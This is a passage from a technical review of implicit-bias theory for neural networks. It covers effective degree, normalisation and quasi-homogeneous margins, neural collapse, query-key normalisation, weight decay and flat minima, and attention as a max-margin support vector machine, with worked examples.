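If training starts from zero, only $w_1$ moves, and the effective degree is 1 although the algebraic degree is 4. The loss is then $e^{-\lVert w\rVert}$, far above what strong separability requires. This example is fragile, because almost any small disturbance of $w_2$ and $w_4$ grows exponentially in $w_1$ and makes the higher-degree terms nonzero. A more robust example, outside the autoregressive model, is a margin such as $u^2-v^4$. Training keeps $v$ small because a larger $|v|$ reduces the margin, so the effective degree is 2 from almost every starting point.

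The effective degree can also depend on where training starts. For the margin $u^2+v^4-u^2v^2$, it is 2 if training starts with $u>2$ and $|v|<\tfrac12$, and 4 if it starts with $v>2$ and $|u|<\tfrac12$. The effective degree is not always a whole number. In a three-step autoregressive example that starts from $w=(-2,1)$, the weight norm grows like $w_2^2$ and the margin like $w_2^3$, so the margin grows like the norm to the power 3/2, and the theorem does not apply.

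The experiments test whether the assumptions can hold together. Katzhendler and colleagues trained autoregressive models with 100 weights on ten random examples, labelled by a random model of the same kind. The examples had a mixture of step counts, such as 1, 3 and 5. The loss approached zero, the direction settled early, and the margins followed their estimated effective degrees. Normalised margins settled at higher values for the examples with the lowest effective degree, as the theorem predicts. The effective degree often differed from the algebraic degree, even though the estimation method favours higher degrees. Katzhendler and colleagues also trained state space models on random data and on ten images of the digits 1 and 8, which were fed in row by row, with some cut short.

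These runs show that the theorem describes real training in some cases, but not how common those cases are. Katzhendler and colleagues discarded runs that failed to fit the data or ended with a loss above 0.001, and averaged five of the rest. They also used normalised gradient descent, which rescales each step by the length of the gradient, because ordinary gradient descent would have taken far longer.

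The models are linear in their inputs and contain no attention, so the length bias remains a hypothesis for transformers. It may not apply to ordinary language-model pretraining, because Katzhendler and colleagues train on the result after all $T$ steps, whereas a language model in pretraining predicts each next token from text it is given. Each of those predictions passes through the same number of layers, however long the preceding text is.

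## What normalisation layers do to the margin

Normalisation layers, like softmax, fall outside the theory of near-homogeneous networks. Almost every transformer has them, usually two in each block and one before the output. They make the length of some weights irrelevant to the prediction, so the margin can grow only through the remaining weights. This changes which norm training minimises and, in part, which classifier it finds.

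### Weights whose length does not matter

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ feeds straight into a normalisation layer, so that the layer receives $Wx$. Multiplying $W$ by $c>0$ multiplies both the centred input and its standard deviation by $c$, and their ratio stays the same. The training loss therefore satisfies $\mathcal L(cW)=\mathcal L(W)$ for every $c>0$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

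$$\langle\nabla\mathcal L(W),\,W\rangle=0.$$

Such weights are *scale-invariant*, and their gradient is orthogonal to the weights themselves. The same identity holds for the margin of each example. In a homogeneous network, lengthening the weights raises every positive margin, but here it has no effect. (Real layers add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance is very slightly inexact.)

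Gradient flow keeps the length of scale-invariant weights constant because the gradient is always orthogonal to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ increases their squared length by $\eta^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$. The gradient at $cW$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $W$, so longer weights turn more slowly.

In a transformer, the invariance applies to a group of weights scaled together. Because of the residual connections, doubling a single feed-forward matrix $W_2$ changes that block's share of the sum. If we double the input embeddings and every $W_O$ and $W_2$ together, the sum doubles and the next normalisation cancels the doubling. When a final normalisation precedes the output vector, so that $f=v\cdot\mathrm{LN}(y_T)$, the prediction does not change. Under gradient flow, the joint length of this group is constant.

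### A theorem with different scaling rates

A single degree of homogeneity cannot describe a network in which some weights set the scale of the output and others have no influence on it. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give each weight $\theta_i$ its own rate $\lambda_i\ge0$. A network is *quasi-homogeneous* if, for some choice of rates that are not all zero,

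$$f(c^{\lambda_1}\theta_1,\dots,c^{\lambda_m}\theta_m;x)=c\,f(\theta;x)\quad\text{for all } c>0.$$

Euler's identity becomes $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\,\partial f/\partial\theta_i=f$, where $\lambda_i$ is the rate of parameter $\theta_i$. In a homogeneous network of degree $M$, every parameter has rate $1/M$. In a two-layer ReLU network with an output bias, that bias has rate 1 and the other parameters have rate ½. If a network normalises its last hidden features, its output layer has rate 1 and everything before it can have rate 0.

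The theorem has the same premises as Lyu and Li's, apart from the scaling rule. It also makes two assumptions about the *rescaled weights* $\hat\theta_i=c^{-\lambda_i}\theta_i$, where $c$ is chosen at each moment so that $\sum_i\lambda_i\hat\theta_i^2=1$.

1. *Convergence*: the rescaled weights settle to a limit.
2. *Conditional separability*: the classifier needs its fastest-scaling weights. In any rescaled setting that separates the data, the length of this part is at least some fixed $\kappa>0$.

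Under these assumptions the limit is, up to a choice of $c$, a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i=\lambda_{\max}}\lambda_i\theta_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_jf(\theta;x_j)\ge1\ \text{for every } j.$$

Only the weights with the highest rate enter the norm. The reason is that late in training each weight moves at a speed proportional to $\lambda_i\theta_i=\lambda_ic^{\lambda_i}\hat\theta_i$. That speed must match the gradient. Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the margins with respect to $\theta_i$, evaluated at $\hat\theta$ and averaged with more weight on the examples with small margins. Differentiating the scaling rule shows that the gradient at the actual weights is $c^{1-\lambda_i}G_i$. Equating the two and collecting common factors into a constant $K>0$ gives

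$$G_i=K\,\lambda_i\,c^{-2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_i)}\,\hat\theta_i.$$

For the fastest weights, the power of $c$ on the right-hand side equals 1, which gives the usual first-order condition for a weight that counts towards the norm. For the others, the right-hand side vanishes as $c$ grows, leaving $G_i=0$, the condition for a weight that doesn't count towards the norm. With rates of 1 and ½, the slower weight counts only a hundredth as much as the faster one at $c=100$.

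### What the reduced norm favours

Leaving weights out of the norm can damage a classifier. In an example by Kunin and colleagues, the data fill two balls of radius $r$, one centred on a unit vector $\mu$ with label +1 and the other on $-\mu$ with label −1. The classifier is linear in $x$, but some of its coefficients are single weights and others are products of weights. A two-dimensional case is $f=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2\theta_3x_2$, where $\theta_1$ has rate 1 and the other two weights have rate ½, so only $\theta_1$ counts towards the norm.

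With $\mu=(0.866,\,0.5)$ and $r=0.6$, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier points along $\mu$ and leaves a gap of 0.4 between the decision boundary and each ball. It needs the coefficients $(2.17,\,1.25)$ to reach a margin of 1. If only the first coefficient is penalised, the best choice is $(1.87,\,2.82)$, which has a larger norm and reduces the gap to 0.295. Shrinking the balls to $r=0.51$ widens the ordinary classifier's gap to 0.49, but the other classifier's gap shrinks to 0.15 because $x_2$ alone now nearly separates the balls and that classifier relies on it almost entirely.

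Below $r=0.5$ the classifier does not need $\theta_1$, so conditional separability fails. Kunin and colleagues trained a three-coordinate version with rates of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier stopped using the fastest weight when $r$ fell to 0.5 and the next fastest when it fell to 0.25, and robustness collapsed each time. They conjecture that training generally discards the fastest weights if it can and then minimises the norm of the next fastest. A normalised network cannot discard its output layer, because its output would then be zero.

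Batch normalisation offers another case in which the reduced norm has a simple solution. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, study the classifier

$$f(w,\gamma;x)=\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x}{s(w)},\qquad s(w)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(w\cdot x_i)^2,$$

for data with mean zero. The vector $w$ is scale-invariant, so only $\gamma$ counts towards the norm. Write $m_i=y_i\,w\cdot x_i/s(w)$. The average of $m_i^2$ is 1 by construction, so the smallest $m_i$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all of them do. The best classifier under the reduced norm therefore gives every training example the same margin. Cao and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this *uniform margin* if a classifier with equal margins exists and the initial $w$ and the step size are small. The differences between margins shrink like $\exp(-C\log^2t)$, far faster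 than the $1/\log t$ of the plain linear classifier.

Cao and colleagues present this as a case in which gradient descent misses the maximum margin, which is true of distances in input space. Suppose the data are $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$ with label +1, plus their mirror images with label −1. The support vector machine solution is the direction $(1,0)$, whose decision boundary lies at distances of 1 and 3 from the points. Equal margins require the direction $(1,-2)$, whose boundary is only 0.447 from each point. However, Cao and colleagues also construct two tasks in which a linear convolutional network with equal margins across all patches of an image is provably more accurate than the maximum-margin classifier. Layer normalisation treats each token separately and does not link the margin of one example to those of the others, so the result does not carry over to transformers.

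### Neural collapse, optimal and reached

For a deep network with several classes, the reduced norm favours a pattern called *neural collapse*, which often appears in classifiers trained well past perfect accuracy. The last hidden features of all examples in a class converge to a single point. These class points are centred on the origin and equally far from one another, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. The output vector of each class aligns with its point.

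Kunin and colleagues derive neural collapse from their theorem. If layer normalisation fixes the length of the last features, only the output layer counts towards the norm being minimised, and spreading the classes out as evenly as possible achieves a margin of 1 with the smallest norm. For three classes and features of length 1, output vectors of length ⅔ at angles of 120° suffice. Every global optimum is collapsed, provided that there are at least as many features as classes and that the earlier layers can place the features anywhere the normalisation allows. However, the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which may not be a global optimum.

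Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove a result for complete networks without assuming that features can be placed freely. Their networks have layer normalisation, and the training objective includes an explicit penalty on squared weights. As the number of blocks $L$ grows, all global optima approach neural collapse, at a distance of about $L^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the fact that a deep residual network can move its features with a small total squared weight. To multiply a number by $e^a$, each of $L$ layers of the form $x\mapsto(1+w)x$ needs a weight of about $a/L$, so the total squared weight is about $a^2/L$. In the limit the earlier layers add nothing to the penalty, so again only the output layer matters.

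That calculation applies to blocks with one feed-forward matrix. Standard transformer blocks have two, so the factor becomes $1+w_1w_2$, each weight has to be about $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the sum of squared weights stays near $2a$ at any depth. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues' result requires a penalty on the earlier layers that falls faster than $1/\log L$. They also assume that identical contexts always have the same label, which is reasonable for sentiment analysis but false for language-model pretraining, where many words can follow the same text. A small GPT-2 model has only 768 features for 50,257 tokens, too few for a regular simplex.

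With one feed-forward matrix per block and a constant penalty, the total squared weight of the earlier layers goes to zero at the optimum. That total includes the key and query weights, so each attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly.

The theory doesn't establish which solution training reaches, so Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks by gradient descent on two image datasets and a set of film reviews. Deeper networks had more collapsed features, as the theory predicts for the optimum. However, some runs were unstable, and the results include only those that converged.

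Without a penalty on the weights, neural collapse may not be the optimum. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a product of matrices applied to freely trainable features, with no residual connections or normalisation. In this setting, all matrices count towards the norm. With at least three matrices after the features and at least four classes, neural collapse does not have the largest margin, because matrices of low rank (with few independent directions) keep more of their size when multiplied together. For ten classes and three such matrices, a rank-2 solution can have logits (class scores) about 9.5 times as large as those of a collapsed solution with the same weight norms. Collapse is still a local optimum, and the paper shows that random starting weights in wide networks push early training towards it, so training may reach collapse even when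 another solution has a larger margin.

### Does the theorem cover a transformer?

The theorem of Kunin and colleagues appears to cover every transformer with a linear output layer. The output of such a transformer is $f=v\cdot h(\theta';x)$, where $v$ contains the output layer's weights and $\theta'$ contains all the other weights. If $v$ has rate 1 and $\theta'$ has rate 0, $f$ is quasi-homogeneous, even if $h$ contains softmax or GELU. Conditional separability also holds, because $\hat v$ always has length 1.

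The convergence assumption fails. Dividing a weight by $c^0$ leaves it unchanged, so every weight with rate 0 has to converge to a finite value. In a plain two-layer ReLU network, the hidden weights cannot converge because they grow along with the output weights, and the correct rates are ½ for both. Normalisation layers limit the growth of many of a transformer's inner weights, but the key and query weights can still grow, and they diverge in the token selection results in the next section. Kunin and colleagues describe a similar failure in residual networks, where a block's weights can grow until its skip connection is negligible.

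Both outcomes occur in the small attention head $f=v\,s(kq)$ of the previous section. With a single training example, $kq$ grows without bound. The reduced problem, minimising $v^2$ subject to $v\,s(kq)\ge1$, has only one KKT point with positive $v$, at $k=q=0$ and $v=2$. Attention is even at that point, but training concentrates it on one token. When two examples need different tokens, $kq$ converges to $\log3$ and the theorem applies. The reduced problem is minimised at $v=\tfrac43$ and $s=\tfrac34$, exactly the proportions that gradient flow reaches. The rescaled limit also preserves the value of $kq$, which cannot be recovered from the direction of the full weight vector.

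So the theorem describes a transformer's output layer if something, such as the data, keeps the attention scores finite. If attention can keep sharpening, a margin theory has to track the attention weights separately.

The norm that training penalises in the output layer also depends on whether the final normalisation has a trainable gain $g$. Most do, and the output then depends on the products $u_i=v_ig_i$, leaving the offset aside. Gradient flow keeps $v_i^2-g_i^2$ constant, so the gain grows with the output vector, and both need the rate ½. The smallest possible value of $v_i^2+g_i^2$ for a given $u_i$ is $2|u_i|$, so training penalises the sum of the $|u_i|$ instead of the sum of their squares, which favours predictions that use few features.

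### Normalising queries and keys

The normalisation in front of an attention layer does not bound the layer's scores. It fixes the length of each input vector $z$, but the score $z_tWz_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$ also scales with the key-query matrix $W$, so doubling both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ quadruples the score. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes the pretraining of small language models, notes that queries and keys can grow in this way until the softmax saturates.

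*Query-key normalisation*, which Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, acts one step later. It divides each query $zW_Q$ and each key $zW_K$ by its own length and multiplies their inner product by a gain $g$. The score is then $g$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so it lies between $-g$ and $g$. A token gets the most attention when its own key has cosine 1 and the other $T-1$ keys all have cosine −1. The largest possible attention weight is therefore

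$$p_{\max}=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+(T-1)e^{-g}}=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-2g}}.$$

For $T=1{,}000$ tokens, the maximum attention weight is 0.29 at a gain of $g=3$ and 0.957 at $g=5$. A weight of $p$ requires a gain of at least $\tfrac12\log\frac{(T-1)p}{1-p}$, so a weight of 0.99 requires at least 5.75 with a thousand tokens and 9.2 with a million. If the other keys are orthogonal to the query rather than opposite to it, the exponent is $-g$ instead of $-2g$, and the maximum weight for a thousand tokens at $g=5$ is only 0.13.

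The bound can be very loose in practice. Henry and colleagues start the gain at $\log_2(L^2-L)$, where $L$ is close to the length of the longest training sequences. For their English–Vietnamese data, $L$ is 72, so the gain starts at 12.3 and an attention weight can come within about $10^{-9}$ of 1. They aimed to make diffuse attention easier to learn, and their average score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose by 0.93 points across five small datasets. Gains are also not comparable between models. *IMU-1* divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries instead of by its length, so a gain of 1 allows scores as large as the number of entries in a query.

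A fixed gain removes the main obstacle to applying the quasi-homogeneous theorem. The output no longer depends on the scale of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so gradient flow keeps their norms constant. The other inner weights cannot diverge either if the feed-forward parts use ReLU without biases and the output vector is separate from the embeddings. The joint norm of the embeddings and all the matrices $W_O$ and $W_2$ is constant. Doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so $\lVert W_1\rVert^2-\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ is constant and $W_1$ is also bounded. The same argument covers $W_V$ and the gains and offsets of the inner normalisations. Only the output vector and the final normalisation can grow, as the theorem requires. Convergence must still be assumed, because bounded weights can keep moving indefinitely without converging.

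If the gain is trainable, attention scores can keep growing through it. In a run described in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose ever more slowly and then levelled off, and the paper attributes the remaining growth to the learned gains. The growth was more of a problem in the transformer for tabular data described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026). The gains in one layer kept growing while the training loss barely changed, and the developers eventually removed them. *nGPT* (2024) normalises the weight matrices as well as the queries and keys but keeps trainable scaling factors, so its scores have no fixed bound either. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists other ways to limit growth, such as soft-capping, which limits the scores themselves, and QK-clip, which shrinks the weights whenever scores pass a threshold.

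### Weight decay and flat minima

Practical training takes finite steps and usually applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step. In a homogeneous network, this limits how large the margin can become. Shrinking scale-invariant weights does not change the network's output, but it makes the next gradient step change their direction more. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) shows that this produces a different implicit bias, towards flat minima.

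With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the direction $w/\lVert w\rVert$ moves as if its learning rate were

$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Near a minimum the gradient is small, so weight decay shrinks $\lVert w\rVert$, which raises $\tilde\eta$. In a valley with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\tilde\eta h$. Once $\tilde\eta$ exceeds $2/h$, the steps overshoot by more each time. The gradient then grows and increases $\lVert w\rVert$ again, which lowers $\tilde\eta$. The weights end up oscillating across the valley at the edge of stability, and a slight tilt in this motion carries them along the valley towards lower curvature. Lyu, Li and Arora prove this for smooth, fully scale-invariant losses when $\eta\lambda$ is small and training starts close to a smooth set of minima.

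In linear regression with batch normalisation, gradient descent with weight decay drifts towards the zero-loss solution whose linear coefficients have the smallest norm, however small the learning rate is. Gradient flow can stop at any zero-loss solution, because weight decay then changes only the speed at which the direction of the weights moves. This seriously limits margin theorems that rely on infinitely small steps.

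The effect also appears in an image classifier. Lyu, Li and Arora trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with all its weights scale-invariant. After about 680 steps it classified every training image correctly, and its test accuracy was 69.1%. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, curvature kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy eventually reached 84.3%. Removing either batch normalisation or weight decay eliminated this late improvement. A rise in test accuracy long after the network fits the training data is therefore not in itself evidence that weights and margins are growing.

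### Training without layer normalisation

Experiments from 2026 show what happens to transformers when these layers are gone. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, begin with the final normalisation. Let $h$ be the last hidden vector of a token and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. With the final normalisation in place, $\langle\nabla_h\ell,h\rangle=0$. Without it, if the model gives the correct token probability $p$ and a positive margin $m$,

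$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle\le-(1-p)\,m<0,$$

so a gradient step on $h$ makes it longer. The inner layers can now raise the margin by enlarging $h$, a job that the final normalisation reserves for the output layer.

Kanavalau and colleagues tested this by gradually replacing normalisation layers with fixed linear maps during training. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on short stories, replacing all but the final normalisation layer raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they replaced the final one too, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that held the length of $h$ near a fixed target suppressed most of this growth, and the loss ended 0.8% to 1.8% above that of the model with ordinary normalisation. In the smallest GPT-2 model they fine-tuned, the loss was 3.013 with all normalisation layers, 3.058 with only the final one, and 3.069 with none.

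*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.0087, after replacing all 25 normalisation layers with fixed maps in a model of GPT-2's size. The model uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. A trained transformer can therefore compute nearly the same function without normalisation. But these models had normalisation early in training, when it could still influence which solution they found. Even after it is removed, the theorem for near-homogeneous networks doesn't cover models that keep softmax attention.

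Training without layer normalisation from the start has larger effects, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the amount of data. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, replaced it with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which bounds each activation but does not make the preceding weights scale-invariant. In a model with 64 million parameters, this lowered the validation loss by 27.3% when the training set had 1 million tokens and raised it by 18.8% when it had 118 million. On the small set, the normalised model had memorised its data, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. The tanh model had a higher training loss, 2.47, but a lower validation loss, 6.82. About half of its activations were in the flat part of the tanh, compared with 23% on the larger set. Verma concludes that the bound limits what the network can fit, which helps when the network would otherwise memorise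 its data and hurts when data are plentiful. All runs used fewer than two training tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the usual recommendation, so they do not establish how the replacement affects a fully trained language model.

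## Margins between tokens: attention as a support vector machine

In the theorems so far, each training example has a margin that compares the network's output with a label. An attention head also has a margin within every sequence, which is the gap between the *attention score* (the number that goes into the softmax) of the leading token and the scores of the other tokens. As this gap widens, the softmax weight on the leading token approaches 1. In the small head discussed earlier, where values and scores grew together, the limiting direction of the weights did not identify the token the head attended to. If the values stay fixed and only the attention weights are trained, the limiting direction does identify the selected token, and a support vector machine problem describes that direction.

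### A head with one trainable vector

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study a very small model of this kind. A sequence has tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with keys $k_t=Wx_t$, and the output is

$$f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad s_t=\frac{e^{p\cdot k_t}}{\sum_j e^{p\cdot k_j}}.$$

The output vector $v$ stays fixed, and training changes only $p$, which takes the place of the query. In practice $p$ could be a special token added for classification, or a trainable prompt. Training the key-query matrix $W$ with a fixed query $u$ follows the same path, with $W=u\,p^{\top}/\lVert u\rVert^2$ at every step, if the starting points match and the step size is divided by $\lVert u\rVert^2$.

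The *token score* $\gamma_t=y\,(v\cdot x_t)$ measures how much a token would help the correct label if attention selected it alone. It depends on the value of the token and not on its key. Multiplying the output by the label gives

$$y f=\sum_t s_t\gamma_t,$$

so the ordinary margin of a sequence is a weighted average of its token scores. It can never exceed the highest of them, and it gets there only if one token receives all the attention, which no finite $p$ can achieve. Any loss that always decreases as the margin grows therefore has its lowest value at infinity. This holds even when the best token score is negative and the model misclassifies the sequence, so the margin between tokens can grow where the margin against the label never becomes positive.

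Suppose that attention selects token $\alpha_i$ in sequence $i$. The *attention SVM* for this selection is

$$\min_p\ \lVert p\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{i\alpha_i}-k_{it})\ge1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } t\neq\alpha_i.$$

The constraints compare only tokens within the same sequence, and the labels matter only through the choice of $\alpha_i$. If every $\alpha_i$ has the highest token score in its sequence, the solution is the *globally optimal* direction. A single vector $p$ must satisfy the constraints for all the sequences, so the problem may have no solution. A solution always exists if all labels are +1 and $W$ is invertible, because some $p$ then makes the attention scores equal to the token scores.

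Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sequence of three tokens in the plane. The best token has the key $(-0.1,\,1)$, and the rejected tokens have the keys $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The constraints are

$$-0.1\,p_1+p_2\ge1,\qquad -1.1\,p_1+p_2\ge1.$$

With only the constraint from $(0,0)$, the shortest solution is the selected key divided by its squared length, $(-0.1,\,1)/1.01\approx(-0.099,\,0.990)$. This vector also satisfies the other constraint, since $0.109+0.990\approx1.10>1$, so it solves the whole problem. Moving the token at $(1,0)$ slightly would not change the solution, because only the constraint from $(0,0)$ determines it.

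### Why the bias comes from the softmax

For linear classifiers, the maximum-margin bias comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Here it comes from the exponentials in the softmax. To see this, differentiate the margin $m=yf$ of one sequence with respect to $p$ when the best token, with index $\alpha$, already has nearly all the attention:

$$\nabla_p m\approx\sum_{t\ne\alpha}e^{-p\cdot(k_\alpha-k_t)}\,(\gamma_\alpha-\gamma_t)\,(k_\alpha-k_t).$$

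This has the same form as the gradient of the exponential loss for a linear classifier whose data points are the differences $k_\alpha-k_t$, all labelled +1. The rejected token with the smallest gap contributes the most, and its share of the sum grows with $p$. The loss enters only as a factor $|\ell'(m)|$ in front of the sum, and this factor tends to a positive constant because $m$ tends to the finite number $\gamma_\alpha$. Tarzanagh and colleagues can therefore use any strictly decreasing loss with a well-behaved derivative, including $\ell(m)=-m$, which has no tail.

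In the three-token example the separation is exact. Let the best token have score 1 and the other two score 0, and start gradient flow at $p=0$. Both coordinates of the gradient share the factor that contains the loss, so it cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{dp_1}{dp_2}=-\frac{0.1+1.1\,e^{p_1}}{1+e^{p_1}}.$$

$p$ follows the same curve under every admissible loss, and only its speed depends on the loss. The ratio starts at $-0.6$, when both rejected tokens have equal influence. As the influence of $(1,0)$ fades, the ratio approaches $-0.1$, its value in the SVM solution.

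The vector $p$ turns slowly toward the SVM direction. With $\ell(m)=-m$, it reaches about $(-3.0,\,11.4)$ at time 110,000. The best token then has 99.999% of the attention, but $p$ still points 9° away from the SVM direction. At time $10^{12}$ it is about 4.5° away. A trained head can select a single token almost perfectly long before its weights resemble the SVM solution.

With several sequences, the loss does affect the route. Consider two sequences whose best tokens have scores $\gamma$ of 1 and 4, while all other tokens score 0. Ignoring the geometry of the keys, each sequence contributes to the gradient in proportion to $|\ell'(\gamma)|\,\gamma$ once attention has nearly settled. Under $\ell(m)=-m$, the sequence with the score of 4 contributes four times as much as the other. Under the logistic loss, the sequence with the score of 1 contributes about 3.7 times as much, because the loss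 is nearly flat at a margin of 4. Tarzanagh and colleagues observed this reversal in their experiments. These constant factors do not change the SVM problem, since they only shift the exponents by fixed amounts while $p$ keeps growing.

### Global and local solutions

The global theorem concerns the *regularisation path*, which follows the minimiser of the loss among all vectors with $\lVert p\rVert\le R$ as $R$ grows. If each sequence has a unique best token and the attention SVM for these tokens has a solution, the path converges in direction to that solution. This happens because, at length $R$, a direction with smallest gap $\mu$ has a loss about $e^{-R\mu}$ above the infimum, up to constants, so for large $R$ the best direction is the one with the largest $\mu$.

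Gradient descent follows the local slope from its starting point, so it may not find that minimiser. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence to the global direction from every starting point only for a single training sequence whose rejected tokens all have equal scores. For several sequences with equal scores, they prove that $p$ grows without bound but do not determine its direction. They note that the restriction to one sequence is tight.

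For general scores, training can end at a *locally optimal* direction, which is the attention SVM solution for a locally optimal selection of tokens. In the SVM solution for any selection, the rejected tokens whose constraints are tight are the *neighbours* of the selected token. The selection is locally optimal if every selected token scores higher than all its neighbours, whatever the scores of tokens further away. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to such a direction if it starts at a small enough angle to that direction and far enough from the origin, with a small enough step size.

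Suppose the three keys above, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-0.1,\,1)$, have scores 0, 1 and 2. Selecting the token with score 1 requires $p_1\ge1$ and $1.1p_1-p_2\ge1$. The SVM solution is $p=(1,0)$, where only the first constraint is tight. The only neighbour is therefore the token with score 0, so the selection is locally optimal even though the token with score 2 is better.

Suppose training starts at $p=(R,0)$. The best token then has $e^{-0.1R}$ times as much attention as the worst one. For large $R$, the gradient mostly pushes attention away from the worst token, which drives $p$ further along the same axis and makes the best token matter even less. Gradient flow that starts beyond $R\approx24$ stays with the middle token forever. From a smaller $R$ it eventually switches to the best token, and from $p=0$ it moves toward the best token immediately. This trap is not a serious concern, because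 training would have to start with the middle token already holding all but about four parts in $10^{11}$ of the attention. With many sequences, though, the best selection may have only a tiny margin or no feasible solution, and training then tends to settle on a local solution with a larger margin.

High dimension helps in two ways. First, it makes the constraints feasible. With $n$ sequences of length $T$, a single vector $p$ has to meet $n(T-1)$ constraints, which is possible for almost all keys once the dimension is at least $n(T-1)$. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) points out that if training adjusts the whole key-query matrix and each sequence has its own query, a dimension larger than both $n$ and $T$ is enough for almost every dataset. Second, high dimension removes locally optimal wrong selections, because random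 keys in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and more of the constraints become tight. If the three keys above were the unit vectors of three-dimensional space, selecting the first would require $p=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, with both constraints tight. The best token would then be a neighbour of any wrong selection, so no wrong selection could be locally optimal.

Simulations that train the whole matrix agree with this account. Across 500 random datasets per dimension, each with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that reached the global direction rose towards 100% as the dimension grew. Runs reached the global direction more often than all constraints were nearly tight, so tightness appears to be sufficient but not necessary. It remains a conjecture that gradient descent always reaches the global direction when every constraint of the best selection is tight and every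 other selection has a better token among its neighbours. These simulations also do not resemble language-model training, where the number of sequences exceeds the dimension by many orders of magnitude.

Tarzanagh and colleagues show that, for almost all keys and distinct token scores, regularisation paths confined to a narrow cone can end only in locally optimal directions. They do not show this for training by gradient descent.

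They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and tracked the attention of its classification token in the last layer. The attention started out spread over the image's 256 patches and later concentrated on a few, while the norm of the key-query matrix grew. The theory predicts both trends. But growth in many directions would sharpen attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether the weights approach an SVM solution.

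### How quickly the weights turn

Vasudeva and colleagues give conditions under which training reaches the global direction with several sequences, and they bound the time it takes. Their model trains the whole key-query matrix, and each sequence supplies its own query $z_i$, namely its first token. The attention SVM becomes

$$\min_W\ \lVert W\rVert_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\cdot W(x_{i\alpha_i}-x_{it})\ge1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } t\ne\alpha_i.$$

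The *Frobenius norm* $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The algorithm is normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that every step has the same length.

The theorem has these assumptions:

1. All rejected tokens in a sequence have the same token score.
2. Tokens from different sequences are nearly orthogonal, except that the best tokens of one class must have much larger inner products with each other than with tokens of the other class.
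3. The initial weights are small, but they may point in any direction.

Then, after $t$ steps, the distance between $W/\lVert W\rVert_F$ and the direction of the SVM solution is at most a constant times $\log t/\sqrt t$. The norm of $W$ grows in proportion to $t$, and the attention on all rejected tokens decays to zero exponentially fast. A central step in the proof is to show that the attention on a best token never falls below a fixed positive level, so the weights cannot get stuck in the flat regions around bad selections.

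Plain gradient descent can be much slower. Vasudeva and colleagues construct a single sequence with the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, for which training changes only the top left entry of $W$. That entry grows like $\log t$, while the others keep their initial values. The direction error is therefore about $1/\log t$, because the initial weights take that long to become negligible. Ignoring constants, the bounds at a million steps are 0.014 for normalised steps and 0.072 for plain ones. At $10^{12}$ steps they are 0.00003 and 0.036. If $W$ starts at exactly zero in this example, plain gradient descent has the right direction from the first step, so the gap is due more to the initial weights than to the difficulty of finding the margin.

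The rates assume near-orthogonality, which restricts them to small datasets in very high dimensions. In their Gaussian example, Vasudeva and colleagues need a dimension $d$ of order $n^2T^2$, up to logarithms, for $n$ sequences of length $T$, because inner products between random vectors are smaller than their squared lengths by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, and that factor has to exceed $nT$. For 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, the dimension would be around $10^{10}$.

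Outside the theorem's assumptions, the advantage of normalised steps depends on the task. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT, normalised steps fitted the training data much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but they were slower in the vision experiments.

### Separate keys and queries favour low rank

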